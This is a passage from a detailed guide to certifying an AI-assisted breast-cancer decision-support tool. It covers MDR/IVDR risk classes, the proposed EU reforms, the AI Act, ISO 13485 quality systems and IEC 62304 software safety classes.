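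The manufacturer proposes a class and gives its reasons, which the notified body accepts or disputes. If they cannot agree, the authority in the manufacturer's country decides. The table is the best available basis for that argument, but a manufacturer that relies on it needs to explain in its file why a clinician would not simply follow the output.

### The example tool's class

After surgery for early breast cancer, the choice of further treatment can affect whether the patient lives, so the manufacturer should assume the situation is critical. The class then depends on how much each function's output influences the treatment decision.

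F1 gives survival odds with and without each treatment but doesn't recommend a treatment. It informs the decision, so it is class IIa. An assessor could object that the difference between the two survival figures is often the reason for choosing chemotherapy, which would mean F1 drives the decision and is class IIb.

Clinicians are likely to give less treatment to patients F2 labels low-risk, so F2 drives management and is class IIb. The sales slide about skipping chemotherapy would make class IIb much harder to defend, because it presents F2 as making the treatment decision, which would put F2 in class III.

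F3's draft guides the next treatment even though an oncologist edits it, so F3 most naturally falls in class IIb. If the manufacturer redesigned F3 to list options, which the American rules also encourage, it would resemble the BRCA example and might be class IIa.

A product sold as one device takes the class of its riskiest function, so the whole tool is class IIb. The manufacturer could sell F1 separately in class IIa. That would make sense if some hospitals wanted only the formula, but the manufacturer would have to keep a second set of technical documentation.

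### Cancer software under the IVDR

The IVDR has its own classes, from A for the lowest risk to D for the highest. Its rules are simpler for cancer because the class doesn't depend on whether software drives or informs a decision. Devices for screening, diagnosing or staging cancer are class C, including the tumour-sequencing program described earlier.

A recurrence predictor fits these words less neatly. If the manufacturer rebuilt F2 around the gene-expression score, so that the IVDR applied, F2 would not screen for, diagnose or stage a cancer. The MDCG mentions software that combines several genes to predict whether a disease will develop or recur, but only to explain that such software is classified separately from the laboratory instrument. Devices that no specific rule covers are class B, but given the consequences of a wrong result, the manufacturer would be wise to plan for class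 C and discuss it with a notified body early.

### What each class triggers

The higher the class, the more of the manufacturer's work an outsider checks and the greater the demands on clinical evidence.

| Class | Who assesses what | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| MDR class I | The manufacturer assesses its own product | None |
| MDR class IIa | A notified body audits the QMS and examines the documentation of at least one device in each category | QMS certificate |
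| MDR class IIb | A notified body audits the QMS and examines the documentation of at least one device in each narrower group of similar devices | QMS certificate |
| MDR class III | A notified body audits the QMS and examines the documentation of every device | QMS certificate and a certificate for the device's technical documentation |
| IVDR class C | A notified body audits the QMS and examines the documentation of at least one device in each narrower group | QMS certificate |

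These are the usual routes for software, but the MDR also allows others, including one in which the notified body examines and certifies a representative version of the product.

The requirements increase most from class I to class IIa, where independent assessment begins. A manufacturer can sell class I software as soon as it has completed the documentation, signed the declaration and registered the product, with no independent review unless an authority later asks for one. For a company with a single product, moving from IIa to IIb makes less difference than it seems to, because any sample of devices chosen for assessment must include that product. Class III adds a separate certificate and closer scrutiny.

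A certificate currently lasts at most five years, after which the notified body must recertify the product. In the meantime, it audits the company at least once a year and makes at least one unannounced visit every five years. The product carries the notified body's four-digit number next to the CE mark, so a buyer can see whether an independent body was involved.

### Time and money

For software like the example tool, a first certificate commonly takes more than a year, and the notified body's fees typically run to tens of thousands of euros. The manufacturer's own work on documentation and clinical evidence usually costs more. Notified bodies must publish lists of their standard fees, so a small company can compare them before applying, but waiting times are harder to compare.

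The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which would reform both device regulations, reports that there were very few notified bodies when the regulations took effect. By December 2025 there were 51 for the MDR and 19 for the IVDR, but the Commission's evaluation still found that compliance costs were high and often disproportionate, and that manufacturers could not predict how long certification would take. Such uncertainty is a serious problem for a start-up, which has to pay its staff while it waits.

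The Commission estimates that its reforms would save more than €3 billion a year. This would be roughly €80,000 for each of Europe's 38,000 or so medical technology companies if spread evenly, but companies would not benefit equally and some of the savings would go to others. Around 90% of these companies are small or medium-sized, and most of those have fewer than 50 employees.

The proposal would also require notified bodies to cut their standard fees by at least 50% for micro-enterprises and 25% for small ones, according to *Radical simplification of the MDR and IVDR*, an analysis by the German law firm Gleiss Lutz. If a notified body normally charged €60,000, a micro-enterprise with eight employees would pay at most €30,000. The fee cut would not shorten the wait or reduce the cost of clinical evidence.

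### Apps CE marked under the old directive

Many oncology apps came onto the market under the directive that the MDR replaced on 26 May 2021. ONCOassist, a collection of calculators for oncologists, got its CE mark under that directive. Vinehealth, a British company, offered class I apps that let people with cancer record their symptoms and medication.

Under the directive, software that only performed calculations was generally class I, so its manufacturer could affix the CE mark without a notified body. Rule 11 moved most of this software into a higher class. Without a transition period, manufacturers would have had to take it off the market until they had certificates, and there were too few notified bodies to issue them. Lawmakers therefore gave manufacturers a transition period and later extended it.

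As the European Commission explains, the MDR's transition ends on 31 December 2027 or 31 December 2028, depending on the device's class and on certain conditions. Software that was class I under the directive and now needs a notified body has until the end of 2028 if its manufacturer:

- signed the declaration of conformity before 26 May 2021
- had a QMS that met the MDR, and had applied to a notified body, by 26 May 2024
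- signed an agreement with that notified body by 26 September 2024
- has kept the product in line with the old directive and free of unacceptable risks
- has not significantly changed its design or intended purpose.

A manufacturer that missed the 2024 deadlines can no longer use the transition period. The IVDR has a similar transition period, which ends in 2027, 2028 or 2029 depending on the device's risk class.

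The ban on significant changes is a problem in oncology because treatments keep changing. A manufacturer can correct a coding error, but adding a new calculator or patient group may end the product's right to stay on the market. This gives companies a reason to leave a product unchanged even when it should be updated, for example because its survival formula predates modern HER2 drugs.

An old CE mark is therefore a poor guide to an app's class today. If ONCOassist entered the market now, its staging and prognostic calculators would probably be class IIa at least, for the same reasons as F1. Vinehealth's apps are harder to classify without knowing exactly what each version does. A diary that only stores symptoms and shows them to a nurse is not a device. If the app analyses the symptoms and advises the patient to call the hospital, it provides information for a decision and is class IIa or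 higher. Very few symptom apps would fall between these two cases and be class I.

Hospitals can check an app's current status in the manufacturer's declaration of conformity, which names the law and the class. A declaration under Regulation 2017/745 means the manufacturer has moved to the MDR, while one that cites Directive 93/42/EEC means the app relies on the MDR's transitional rules. For apps still under the directive, the hospital should ask for proof of the agreement with the notified body. Great Britain's rules are also based on the old directive, so an app's class there may differ from its class in the EU.

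The example tool is new, so none of this applies to it. Its manufacturer needs a certificate under the MDR before the first sale.

### The Commission's plan for reform

On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying both regulations. *Medical devices* (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, traces the proposal to the evaluation's finding that the current rules had led to unnecessary costs and administrative bottlenecks.

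The proposal would remove the five-year limit on certificates. Notified bodies would instead review each product periodically while its certificate was valid, with the effort depending on the risk. They would also be less involved in the initial assessment of class IIa and IIb devices. This seems reasonable for F1, whose formula is public and rarely changes. The case is weaker for F2, because a prediction model can become less accurate as treatments and patients change, and a certificate's expiry gives the notified body a fixed time to reassess it. Whether periodic reviews could replace that reassessment would depend largely on how thorough they were.

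Other changes would affect how a manufacturer gets its certificate. The manufacturer could discuss its plans with the notified body before and after submitting them, under documented procedures, and the two could agree in advance on certain later changes to the product. National authorities would mediate disputes between them, and the European Medicines Agency would help authorities coordinate their classification decisions. This coordination could make it easier to predict how Rule 11 will be applied, since the Commission's evaluation found that national authorities and notified bodies do not apply the law consistently enough.

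The proposal would let hospitals that build their own tools transfer them to another institution in the interest of patient safety or public health. The cancer centre with its own recurrence predictor might then be able to share it with a neighbouring hospital.

The Commission's evidence is somewhat one-sided. Of the 427 submissions to its call for evidence, companies and business associations sent about 61%, notified bodies sent five and consumer organisations sent one. The Commission did not carry out a formal impact assessment because it considered one unnecessary for targeted simplification. It makes a strong case that the current system is slow and expensive, but it has shown less about what patients would lose if notified bodies checked fewer products.

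### Would software fall to class I?

The proposed Rule 11 would change the default class for medical software. Software is now usually class IIa, with class I covering only what the rule doesn't place higher. According to Gleiss Lutz, the new rule would generally put medical software in class I if its output "confers a clinical benefit" and serves a purpose such as diagnosis, treatment or prognosis. Listed exceptions would then raise the class according to the patient's situation.

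The dispute is about those exceptions. Gleiss Lutz points out that the wording could place software in class IIa merely because people use it in "non-serious situations". The exceptions would then cover both serious and non-serious situations, leaving hardly any software in class I.

For example, an app that guides arm exercises after breast surgery helps to treat stiffness, which is unpleasant but not dangerous. If the general rule applies, the app is class I and its maker can sell it without involving a notified body. If the exception for non-serious situations applies, the app stays in class IIa, where it probably is today.

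The first reading is better. A general rule whose exceptions cover every situation would have almost no effect, and lawyers usually avoid interpretations with that result. The Commission's summary of the proposal also lists software among the products that would move to lower classes. But a notified body could defend the second reading from the wording, so a company cannot base its business plan on the drafters' intentions. Lawmakers could easily settle the matter by stating what kind of non-serious use belongs in class IIa.

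The outcome for the example tool is much the same on both readings. Early breast cancer is at least a serious situation, so F1, F2 and F3 would all probably stay above class I. The reform would matter more to makers of apps for exercise, sleep or mild side effects than to makers of software that helps to choose chemotherapy. It could still lower the class of F1 or F2, depending on how the final text defines serious and critical situations and whether it takes account of the weight of the information.

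### When the AI Act applies

The AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, imposes its heaviest duties on high-risk AI systems. These include requirements on training data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and the maker's QMS. Software that is itself a medical device is high-risk if it is an AI system and device law requires a notified body to assess it.

F2 and F3 meet both conditions. F1 probably does not count as AI, because it applies a fixed published formula, even though it is part of the same product. Class I devices of this kind do not need a notified body, so AI in class I software is not high-risk by this route.

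If the new Rule 11 moved a machine-learned app from class IIa to class I, the app would therefore lose its independent assessment under the MDR and, as a side effect, its high-risk status under the AI Act. This may be acceptable for an app that suggests arm exercises. It would be a poor result for an app that used a patient's symptoms to decide whether she should call the hospital, if its maker managed to present that as a non-serious situation.

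The high-risk duties do not apply to medical devices yet. They were originally due to start on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. On 7 May 2026 the Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament agreed on a package of amendments, the AI omnibus, which moves the start for AI in products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028. *IA : que prévoit l'accord sur la simplification du règlement sur l'intelligence artificielle* (Wery, 2026) lists a postponed timetable and less double regulation among the package's main elements.

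### The dispute over devices and the AI Act

In December 2025 the Commission had proposed going much further, by moving the MDR and the IVDR from Section A to Section B of Annex I of the AI Act, which lists the product laws linked to the Act. The high-risk duties apply directly to products under the laws in Section A, which include both device regulations. For products under Section B laws, most of the Act does not apply directly, and the Commission only has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes more detailed rules under the product law.

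The argument for moving them is that it would reduce duplicate work. The MDR already requires a manufacturer of F2 to manage risks and to test, document and monitor the software, and a second law with its own vocabulary means more paperwork about the same model. Gleiss Lutz welcomed the plan for this reason, though it came as a surprise after so much work on fitting the two laws together.

The AI Act, however, is explicit about matters the MDR covers only in general terms. If few of the patients in F2's training data were over 80, its predictions for that group may be poor even when its overall accuracy is good. The AI Act requires the provider to examine whether the training data represent the people the system will be used on. An assessor can raise the same problem under the MDR's general requirements on performance and risk, but these do not oblige the manufacturer to address it in those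 terms. Under Section B, this protection would depend on rules the Commission has yet to write.

In the May agreement, the Council and Parliament kept the device regulations in Section A. According to Gleiss Lutz, the Commission is to receive the power, as a compromise, to limit the AI Act's application where the MDR or IVDR ensures an equivalent level of protection. This is a sensible way to remove real duplication if the Commission compares the two laws requirement by requirement.

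The reform of the device regulations reopened the question. Parliament's public health committee voted on its position on 3 December 2026. RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's proposal but added some changes. The same day, the TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection organisations, warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients.

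The member states adopted their own position in the Council on 8 December. TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte* acknowledged progress but again objected to reduced checks and weaker safety requirements for AI. It proposed reducing checks and costs only for manufacturers with a proven record of quality and safety.

The association has a financial interest, since several of its members run notified bodies and earn money from assessments. Its proposal still has merit, because a company's record is better evidence of how the company works than the class of its product. But a start-up has no record, so the plan would not help the manufacturer of the example tool when it needs help most.

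Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a common text, so the present Rule 11 and the five-year limit on certificates remain the law. The manufacturer of the example tool should apply for certification in class IIb now. If it waited for a lower class, which may never come, it would have nothing to sell. The technical documentation for class IIb would also remain useful if the class were later lowered.

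## Setting up the quality management system under ISO 13485

Before the manufacturer can sell the example tool as a class IIb device, a notified body has to audit its quality management system. ISO 13485:2016 sets out the requirements for such a system in clauses 4 to 8. The standard lets a company choose its own working methods, but the company must write them down, follow them and keep records that show it did. Auditors spend much of their time reviewing those records.

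The FDA's *MDSAP Audit Approach* (2024) is the most detailed public account of what auditors look for. It contains the instructions for auditors in the Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP), in which one audit serves the regulators of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States. Notified bodies in the EU have their own procedures but check the same clauses. According to NSF's *MDSAP Audit Approach Update* (2026), a February 2026 revision of the FDA document removed the references to the old American rule and kept the links to ISO 13485.

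### Documents, management and staff

Clause 4.2 covers documents, which describe how to do something and can change, and records, which are evidence of what happened and must stay as they are. The procedure for releasing software is a document, and a signed test report is a record. An auditor asks for the current version of a procedure, its approval and evidence that staff use it. The company must keep a copy of each obsolete document for the lifetime of the device, and for at least two years after release. The MDR sets a longer minimum for technical documentation, ten years after the last device goes on the market.

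The same clause requires a medical device file, which contains or refers to the product's description, intended purpose, labelling and specifications, and the procedures for making, distributing and installing it. For software, making the product mostly means running the automated build. The example tool's file would refer to F1's formula and its source paper, the exact model file for F2, the model version and instructions that F3 uses, the build script, and the installation guide for hospitals. Sales material needs control too. If the slide about skipping chemotherapy had needed approval, a reviewer could have compared it with the intended purpose.

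Clause 5 makes top management responsible for the system. The auditor asks for evidence that a management representative has been appointed, measurable quality objectives and the minutes of management reviews. The FDA suggests also asking for recent requests for staff or money and their outcomes, which are harder to fake than a policy statement. An objective for the example tool might be to start investigating every report of a wrong survival estimate within two working days, and the minutes would show how often the company met it.

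Under clause 6.2, the company defines the competence each job needs and keeps evidence that people have it. Auditors may select for review the training records of staff whose work contributed to a fault. If F2 were released with the wrong model file, for example, they would ask about the engineer who released it. The data scientist who prepares F2's training data should be able to show programming skills and some understanding of how pathologists grade tumours.

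### Design and development

Clause 7.3 covers a product from planning to release. The auditor usually selects one finished project, preferably one with complaints, high risk or recent changes, and follows it through the records. The table shows these records for one small part of F1, the estimated benefit of drugs that target HER2.

| Stage | Record the auditor asks for | The example tool's version |
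|---|---|---|
| Planning | Stages, responsibilities and planned reviews | A two-page plan that names the developer, the tester and the oncologist |
| Inputs | Approved requirements that someone can test | "Show the benefit of HER2 drugs only for HER2-positive tumours" |
| Outputs | Specifications, code and labelling that trace back to the inputs | The rule in the code and the matching sentence in the instructions |
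| Review | Who took part, what they raised and how the team resolved it | The oncologist asks what F1 does when the HER2 result is equivocal |
| Verification | Tests with pass criteria that the team set beforehand | Forty invented patients, each with the expected output |
| Validation | Evidence that the product meets users' needs in realistic use | Oncologists work through sample cases and interpret the benefit correctly |
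| Transfer | Evidence that the released product matches the approved design | The version at the hospital has the same identifier as the version that passed |

The order of events matters most in verification. If the team runs F2 on its test data and then adopts the result as the pass mark, F2 cannot fail the test. Auditors therefore compare the date of the criteria with the date of the test.

The FDA accepts a desk review and a signature for a minor change, but it expects at least one formal review per project, attended by someone who isn't directly responsible for the stage under review. In a small team, that person may have to come from another function or from outside the company.

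### Complaints and corrective action

Under clause 8.2, the company records what the user reported in a complaint and whether it investigated. If it did not investigate, it records why and who made that decision. If a clinician typed a tumour's size in centimetres into a field for millimetres, "User error, closed" would be a poor entry, because the next clinician may make the same mistake.

Clause 8.5 distinguishes between a correction, which fixes the immediate fault, and a corrective action, which removes its cause. Suppose F3's drafts cite a guideline that the cancer society has since replaced. Loading the new edition is a correction. The corrective action starts when the manufacturer investigates why the old edition stayed in use and finds that nobody was responsible for checking for new ones. The manufacturer assigns someone to do this and confirms six months later that the problem has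 not returned. The same gap could leave F1 with outdated coefficients, so the manufacturer adds them to the check too. This is a preventive action because nothing has yet gone wrong with F1.

The auditor asks to see the investigation, the corrective action and evidence that the action worked. A company may decide that a minor fault needs no corrective action, but it has to justify that decision based on the risk.

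### Suppliers

A company stays responsible for any process it outsources, and clause 7.4 requires it to control what it buys. The FDA applies these controls whether or not the company pays. On that reading, a free language model needs as much control as a paid one that does the same job.

The auditor asks for a current list of critical suppliers, including those whose products affect the device's essential functions. For each supplier selected, the file should contain the selection criteria, the evaluation, the purchase requirements and the monitoring results. Auditors are wary of companies that treat all suppliers alike, since the firm that cleans the office doesn't need the same scrutiny as the one that runs F3's model. They should also reject a third-party certificate as the sole basis for an initial evaluation, so the manufacturer can't rely only on its cloud host's security certificate.

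The example tool depends on three outside services, and the manufacturer's bargaining power differs greatly between them.

| Supplier | What a contract can usually secure | What it usually cannot secure |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud host | Where the data sit, availability targets, security reports, notice of major service changes | An on-site audit by a small customer, or a veto over changes |
| Annotation firm | Staff qualifications, use of the manufacturer's instructions, a maximum error rate, audit rights, a log of who labelled what | Correct labels where the patient's record is wrong or incomplete |
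| Language-model supplier | A named model version for a limited time, notice of its retirement, a ban on training with the manufacturer's data | Full details of the training data, a guarantee of accuracy, the same version for the device's lifetime |

Where the contract falls short, the manufacturer has to rely on its own checks. For the cloud host, it can practise restoring a backup and rerun a fixed set of F1 and F2 cases after every platform change.

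The annotation firm read the patient records behind F2 to establish whether and when each cancer came back, and this work needs a different check. If the firm did this for 5,000 patients, an oncologist could re-read 200 of the records, chosen at random, without seeing the firm's answers. If the two readings agree on all 200, the manufacturer can be about 95% confident that they would disagree on fewer than 1.5% of the whole set. The labels could still be wrong, because a recurrence treated at another hospital may be missing from the record.

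F3's supplier is the hardest to control, because it serves many customers and rarely negotiates with a ten-person company. Its terms may restrict medical use, so the manufacturer should read them before designing F3 around the model. The manufacturer should also prepare test cases that any replacement model must pass, and a way to switch F3 off while F1 and F2 keep running. Downloading an open-weight model would protect the manufacturer from unannounced changes and withdrawal, but it would have to host, secure and test the model without a supplier's help.

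Suppliers often resist agreeing to give advance notice of changes. ISO 13485 requires a written agreement on this only where applicable. DQS's *MDSAP Audit Approach Enhancing Supplier Selection in Purchasing* describes MDSAP as stricter, because MDSAP auditors must confirm that an agreement exists. However, another passage of the FDA instructions calls for the agreement only "where possible". A manufacturer whose supplier refuses can therefore argue that an agreement was not possible, provided the manufacturer can detect changes itself.

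European law will soon give manufacturers more leverage over their suppliers. The final text of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its models, tools and services to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. For medical devices this applies from 2 August 2028, and breaches can lead to fines. Free open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose AI models. As written, the rule therefore also requires the publisher of a freely downloadable language model to sign such agreements, though it is hard to see how that would work in practice.

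### Validating the tools behind the system

Clause 4.1.6 requires the manufacturer to validate the software it uses to run its quality system, before first use and, as appropriate, after changes. The effort should be proportionate to the risk. For its complaint tracker, the manufacturer might enter a test complaint, confirm that nobody can close it without a recorded decision, restore the complaint from a backup and file two pages of results. It also needs to check the formulas in any spreadsheet that calculates complaint trends.

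AI coding assistants are harder to validate, because the same request can produce different code on different days and the supplier can change the underlying model. It is also arguable whether clause 4.1.6 covers them, since they help to make the product and do not run the quality system. Clause 7.5.6 has a similar requirement for software used in production. It is sensible to cover the assistants anyway, by validating how the team uses them. The record would list the approved assistants, the tasks and data they may be used for, and the checks that every code change must pass, whether a person or an assistant wrote it.

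Those checks lose much of their value if the assistant also writes them. An assistant that misreads a requirement might write code that treats a missing HER2 result as negative, and then write a test that expects the same behavior. For anything that protects patients, a person should derive the tests from the requirement without looking at the code. If the company let an assistant change and release code with no human review, it would have to show that its automated tests alone catch dangerous errors. That would be very difficult for F3 because its output is free text.

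### The certification audit

Only a notified body can issue the QMS certificate that the MDR requires. Certification bodies issue ISO 13485 certificates, which are voluntary in the EU and do not replace the MDR certificate. Many organisations issue both certificates and combine the audits.

The initial audit has two stages. In Stage 1, the auditor reads the documentation and judges whether the company is ready. In Stage 2, the auditor checks whether the company works as documented and whether the system is effective. Under MDSAP, a partial surveillance audit follows in each of the next two years, and a full re-audit in the third.

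MDSAP auditors normally start with management, go on to complaints and corrective actions, and then examine design and production, checking suppliers along the way. They trace problems from one area to the next. For the outdated guideline in F3, they would go from the complaint to the corrective action, the design change and the training record of the person who made the change. A missing connection between these records may be a nonconformity (a failure to meet a requirement). A serious nonconformity can delay the certificate, while for a minor one the auditor commonly accepts a plan to correct it.

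For many years, weak procedures for corrective action and complaints were the most frequent findings in FDA inspections. A small software company can easily neglect both, where a developer can fix a fault in an hour and sees little point in recording why it happened.

### A realistic path for a team of ten

A company of ten people can meet ISO 13485 because it may scale its procedures to its size and risks. It can declare the requirements for sterile products and implants not applicable if it gives a justification, but it cannot leave out the requirements for design and development.

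Most people will hold several roles. For example, one employee can be both quality lead and management representative. The MDR also requires a person responsible for regulatory compliance. A small company may use someone from outside for this role if that person is permanently available. Internal auditors may not audit their own work, so a colleague or consultant must audit the quality lead's work.

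A team can reasonably plan on nine to twelve months of work to reach Stage 2. In the first two months, it writes down how it already works, compares that with the standard and fills the gaps, producing perhaps twenty short procedures. It then spends several months developing the tool under these procedures, keeping most of the records in its existing issue tracker and code repository. Next, it carries out an internal audit and a management review, and corrects any problems found before Stage 1. The team should approach notified bodies at the start, because the wait for one can take longer than the preparation.

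A company needs to use a new quality management system in real work for months before the Stage 2 audit so that the auditor has records to examine. Buying template procedures saves less time than expected. The templates often describe departments the company does not have, which becomes obvious when the auditor asks a developer to demonstrate a procedure.

### What the American regulation adds

The FDA's Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR) made ISO 13485 compulsory in February 2026. It refers to the 2016 edition, so a later edition will bind manufacturers only if the FDA amends the rule. Manufacturers can view a read-only version of the standard online, according to the FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2026).

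The QMSR makes modest additions to ISO 13485. *Supplemental Provisions*, in the eCFR (the government's online text of federal rules), has one section on records and another on labelling and packaging. The section on records lists what complaint records must contain, such as the device's identifier and the complainant's contact details. The labelling section matters more to makers of physical products. The QMSR also links clauses of the standard to existing American rules on identifying devices, reporting harm and recalling products. It applies design controls even to the lowest-risk devices if software automates them.

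The larger change is that FDA inspectors can now read management reviews, internal audits and reports on supplier audits, including those from before February 2026. The old rule exempted these records from routine inspection. The FDA argues that the change adds no burden because companies already show them to other regulators. Companies may respond by writing blander internal audits, but that would be a mistake, since inspectors are also suspicious of internal audits that never report a problem.

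FDA inspections now cover six areas of the quality system, including outsourcing and purchasing, according to Ropes & Gray's *A QMSR State of Mind* (2026). The FDA neither requires nor issues ISO 13485 certificates, and holding one does not exempt a company from inspection. However, FDA Law Blog's *Understanding FDA's Risk-Based Inspection Model Under QMSR* notes that the agency makes no routine surveillance inspections of companies in MDSAP, though it may still inspect them to investigate or follow up a problem.

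### What the AI Act adds

Article 17 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a quality management system covering thirteen listed aspects. A company with an ISO 13485 system already has much of this, including design control, testing, records and defined responsibilities. The main addition is procedures for collecting, labelling, filtering, storing and retaining the data behind F2 and F3. The manufacturer would have to document, for instance, why it left patients with incomplete follow-up out of F2's training data. Article 17 allows device manufacturers to build these procedures into their existing quality system, so the company does not need a second one.

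Once these duties apply, the notified body will assess the Article 17 system together with the device. Notified bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, so the manufacturer should ask its notified body whether it intends to apply.

The European Union also eased the duties for smaller companies. The quality system must be proportionate to the provider's size, and small and medium-sized companies may meet certain elements in a simplified way. The Commission is to set out this simplified way in guidelines. Companies with partner or linked enterprises don't qualify for it, so a start-up can lose it if a larger company owns a quarter of its shares. The Commission must decide by August 2027 how to use its power to limit duties that overlap with device law.

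EN 18286:2026 is the standard meant to support Article 17 of the AI Act, and it applies to AI providers in any sector. In July, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) called it the first harmonised standard for the Act, although the Official Journal had not yet cited it. An implementing decision later added the citation, and the standard became applicable on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Following EN 18286 can therefore support a presumption of conformity with the parts of Article 17 that it covers, whereas following ISO 13485 gives no such presumption under the AI Act.

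The manufacturer should keep ISO 13485 as its framework, compare it with EN 18286, and add what is missing. Where the two laws overlap, it can wait for the Commission's decisions in 2027 before writing new procedures. It should start keeping records about F2's data now, because staff are unlikely to remember in two years why a particular group of patients was excluded.

### Whether a certificate shows that the advice is right

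A company can follow all its procedures and still sell a tool that gives bad advice, and an audit may not catch it. The FDA tells auditors to check only whether the company carried out a clinical evaluation where it needed one, set acceptance criteria and met them. The audit does not cover premarket review or final decisions on safety and performance. If the manufacturer required F2 to put two patients in the right order of risk only 60% of the time, when chance alone would give 50%, and F2 managed 62%, the records would be in order.

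In the EU, the notified body should still reject that weak criterion, because it also examines the technical documentation, including the clinical evidence. The quality system is meant to make bad advice traceable and correctable. If a hospital reports that F1 overestimates survival, the release records identify every other hospital with the same version, the design file shows where the figure came from, and the corrective action procedure requires someone to find the cause. A one-off test of F1's accuracy would provide none of this, and would be out of date after the next release.

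This defence works best against errors that somebody notices. Outdated coefficients in F1 would pass every test, and clinicians may never complain because no single result looks wrong. The company would catch the problem through its quality system only if it looked for new evidence. A hospital should therefore treat an ISO 13485 certificate as evidence about the company and ask separately for the study showing how well F2 predicts recurrence in patients like its own.

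## Developing the software under IEC 62304

ISO 13485 requires design controls for every medical device but does not explain how to build software. IEC 62304 supplies that detail. Clause 5 covers development, clause 6 maintenance, clause 7 risk management, clause 8 configuration management and clause 9 problem resolution. The standard lists tasks and the records they must produce, and the manufacturer chooses the methods, the document names and the order of work. IEC explains that where a task applies "as appropriate", the manufacturer must either do it or document a justification for leaving it out.

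The number of tasks that apply depends on the software safety class (A, B or C), which reflects the harm a failure could cause. The example tool belongs in class C, the strictest.

### Finding the safety class

The current method comes from the amendment that IEC (2015) made to the original 2006 text. The manufacturer considers the worst case and answers up to three questions:

1. Can the software contribute to a hazardous situation? If not, it is class A.
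2. Is the risk still unacceptable after taking account of controls outside the software? If not, it is class A.
3. How severe is the possible harm? Death or serious injury means class C, and anything less means class B.

A serious injury is one that threatens life, causes permanent damage or needs medical treatment to prevent permanent damage. The software counts as class C until the manufacturer assigns it a class.

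Nearly all decision-support software can contribute to a hazardous situation, because the IEC counts misleading information that could lead to the wrong treatment as one. The software's safety class therefore usually depends on risk controls outside the software. The 2006 text recognised only hardware controls, such as a mechanical stop that limits how far a motor can move, and let them lower the class by one step. This did not help makers of software without hardware. The amendment also accepts an independent software system, healthcare procedures and other means.

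Controls inside the software reduce the risk but do not lower the system's class. Blocking the calculation when the node count is blank is a good safeguard, but F1 stays in class C because the block is part of the software that might fail.

Some guides, including Greenlight Guru's *IEC 62304 software safety classes*, still advise manufacturers to classify software before applying any risk controls. This advice is stricter than the amended text, so a manufacturer that follows it may do unnecessary work but will not do too little.

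### The assumption that software will fail

When choosing the safety class, the manufacturer must assume that the software fails with a probability of 1, because nobody can reliably estimate how many faults testing has missed. A software fault is present from release and gives the same wrong result whenever the same conditions arise, whereas a pump wears out at a rate engineers can measure.

The assumption applies only to the software failure, and later events still have their own probabilities. If F2 labels a high-risk patient as low-risk, the tumour board may still recommend chemotherapy for other reasons, and the cancer may not return even without it. The manufacturer can consider both possibilities when judging whether the risk is acceptable. The Johner Institute finds that manufacturers often overlook the explanation that the assumption is only for determining the safety class. They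 may then treat every imaginable failure as certain harm.

### The reviewing clinician as an outside control

The oncologist who reads the example tool's output is the obvious outside control. Team-NB's *Frequently Asked Questions related to the Implementation of EN 62304:2006* (2013), written by experts from industry and notified bodies, says that a doctor's review cannot lower the safety class, but it interprets the 2006 text, under which only hardware counted. The amended text lists healthcare procedures among the outside controls. The Johner Institute accepts a check by the user if the manufacturer verifies its effectiveness, usually through usability tests.

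A clinician's review can therefore count in principle, but proving that it works is hard. Suppose the manufacturer shows a wrong F1 result to 15 oncologists and all of them notice the error. With so few participants, the true share of oncologists who would miss it could still be as high as 18%, at the 95% confidence level. Busy oncologists in a real clinic may also do worse than those who know they are being tested. The review is weaker still for F2, because an oncologist cannot recalculate the prediction.

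Review by doctors makes harm less frequent but no less severe, so it cannot move the tool from class C to class B. If review makes the risk acceptable, the tool is in class A. Otherwise, it stays in class C. In class A, the manufacturer would not have to document the architecture or test the units of software that influences chemotherapy, on the grounds that doctors would notice the mistakes. A notified body would be right to resist that argument, and the manufacturer should plan for class C.

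### Why device class and safety class differ

F1 on its own would be only a class IIa device, because the device class depends on the intended purpose and F1 only informs a decision. Its software is still in the highest safety class, which depends on what could happen if F1 fails, because a wrong survival estimate could lead to a patient's death. Team-NB confirmed under the old directive that there is no formula for converting one class into the other, and the MDR does not contain one either.

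The device class covers the whole product, but the manufacturer may divide the software into parts, called items, and classify them separately. An item that prints the hospital's logo on a report could be in software safety class A even though the example tool is a class IIb device.

To give an item a lower class, the manufacturer must document why the item cannot contribute to the more serious harm. It must also keep the item from interfering with the rest of the software, for instance by using up the memory that F1 needs. This is called segregation. Team-NB considers separate operating-system processes sufficient in most cases, as long as tests show that the separation works.

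The Johner Institute recommends developing all the software to class C, because arguing about classes can take more time than it saves and developers find it hard to follow different rules within one product. This is good advice for a company of ten people.

### The development process

Clause 5 has eight parts. The table summarises what each class requires.

| Part of clause 5 | Class A | Class B also requires | Class C also requires |
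|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1 Planning | A current plan for development, testing, documents and risk management | Plans for integration tests, control of tools, and a procedure for avoiding common coding defects | The standards, methods and tools that developers will use |
| 5.2 Requirements | Testable requirements that the team has checked | Risk controls as requirements | Nothing more |
| 5.3 Architecture | Nothing | The main items, their interfaces and the needs of bought-in components | Any segregation needed to control risk |
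| 5.4 Detailed design | Nothing | Division into units, the smallest parts | A checked design for each unit and its interfaces |
| 5.5 Units | Code | Acceptance criteria and verification for each unit | Extra criteria, such as how the unit handles errors and limits |
| 5.6 Integration | Nothing | Assembly according to the plan, with tests of the assembled parts | Nothing more |
| 5.7 System testing | Tests of all software requirements, with records | Nothing more | Nothing more |
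| 5.8 Release | Completed verification, a list of known faults, a version record and an archive | An evaluation of the known faults and a record of how the team built the release | Nothing more |

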